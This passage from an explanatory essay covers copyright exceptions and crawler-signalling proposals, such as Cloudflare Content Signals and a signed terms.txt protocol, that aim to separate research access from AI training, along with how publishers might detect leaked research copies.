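The EU's 2019 copyright directive already separates research from commercial training through two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 4 lets anyone copy work they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out, which for online work requires a machine-readable signal. As Lawenda explains, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs. Article 3 lets universities, other research organisations, libraries and museums copy work for scientific research. Owners cannot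 opt out of Article 3, and a contract cannot override it.

In 2024, a court in Hamburg applied Germany's version of this exception to LAION. A photographer had sued because LAION downloaded one of his pictures while building its list of addresses and captions. The court accepted that a non-profit giving away its dataset can be doing scientific research, even if companies also use the dataset.

The exception has limits that matter to auditors:

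- **Who can use it.** A research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research or have a public-interest mission. A commercial auditing firm does not qualify, and a journalist working alone probably doesn't either.
- **Access.** The researcher must already have lawful access, for example through a university's subscription. The exception does not oblige a newspaper to give anyone a free copy.
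- **Sharing.** Researchers may store their copies securely and keep them to verify results, but the exception allows copying and not publication. A university could search ten years of news for leaked tests, but it could not release the collection as a new open corpus.
- **Blocking.** Publishers may take measures to protect the security of their systems. A firewall that rejects unknown bots will also reject a university's crawler unless somebody makes an arrangement.

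The United States has no equivalent exception. Researchers there rely mainly on fair use, which courts apply case by case. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also bans breaking technical measures that control access to copyrighted work. This ban is separate from the rules on copying, so a researcher who gets around a paywall may be liable even if fair use would have covered the copy. Robots.txt is much less likely than a paywall to count as such a measure, because obeying it is voluntary.

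Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from Section 1201. One exemption, in its current form since October 2024, lets researchers at non-profit universities break the protection on films and electronic texts for text and data mining. The university must keep the resulting collection secure, and it must own its copies or have a licence without a time limit, which rules out an ordinary newspaper subscription. In the same round, the Librarian refused an exemption for people who test AI systems for bias and other harms. The Copyright Office had concluded that the testers' main obstacles were companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption from Section 1201 would not remove.

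### Signals that could separate research from training

Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in 2025, already work much like the IETF's proposed line for refusing AI training. An owner adds "Content-Signal: ai-train=no" to robots.txt. Neither system has a term for research. Researchers may infer that research is allowed if the owner doesn't mention it, but a cautious university lawyer may not want to rely on that inference.

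Default settings could undo some of this progress. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a change that Cloudflare announced for 15 September 2026. On new sites, Cloudflare would by default block crawlers in its training category from pages with advertisements, and it would treat a crawler with several purposes according to the most restricted one. More than a fifth of the web uses Cloudflare. If Cloudflare classifies an archive's crawler as collecting for both training and research, new sites will block it from those pages by default, even if their owners have never considered research.

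Chowdhury, an independent researcher, proposes a file called terms.txt that names research and archiving as separate purposes. The chemistry teacher could publish these terms for her exercises:

```
Path: /exercises/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: research   allow   use=full
Purpose: archive    allow   use=full
Purpose: train-ai   deny
```

The file by itself is only a statement, like robots.txt, but the teacher's website can also run software that enforces it:

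1. A crawler asks for a page and declares its purpose. It signs the request with a secret key, which proves who operates it.
2. The website checks the signature and looks up the purpose in the teacher's terms.
3. If a university's crawler has declared research, the website sends the page with a signed receipt. If a developer's crawler has declared AI training, the website refuses.

Chowdhury's test version added less than a thousandth of a second to each request. The receipts could also help auditors. Each one records who received a page, when and for what declared purpose, so a log could prove that a particular developer had obtained the exercises before a test, though not that it had trained on them.

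The second line of the file is the weak point. Pupils' browsers do not sign their requests, so the teacher has to admit unsigned visitors, and a dishonest crawler can pretend to be a pupil's browser. If she changed "allow" to "challenge", the site would turn away both the crawler and the pupils. Chowdhury accepts that no protocol can make a crawler identify itself or control what happens to a page after delivery.

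The proposal also leaves open what counts as research. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 so that others could study it, so the work was both research and AI training. If "train-ai" covers every model, the teacher's terms allow auditors to search her exercises but not to use them to train the open models they test their methods on. But if "research" covers Olmo 3, her exercises will appear in a corpus that any company can download.

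### Why publishers fear leaks

Publishers have good reason to worry that copies made for research will reach commercial developers. Meta, for example, trained its first Llama model on Books3, which had circulated as part of EleutherAI's research corpus. A research-only licence does little to prevent this when anyone can download the files anonymously.

An archive could reduce the risk by checking its users' identities and forbidding them to pass the data on. It could also add different invented passages to each researcher's copy, then test whether a commercial model predicts any of them unusually well. Judging by the experiments of Banaei and colleagues, this test would need between about a dozen and a hundred such passages, and access to the model's word probabilities.

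These precautions protect publishers by making the collection less open, so anyone who wants to check an auditor's finding must also apply for access. Publishers might agree to let a few trusted libraries hold the copies and run searches for other people. A second team that doubted a finding could then ask the library to repeat the search.
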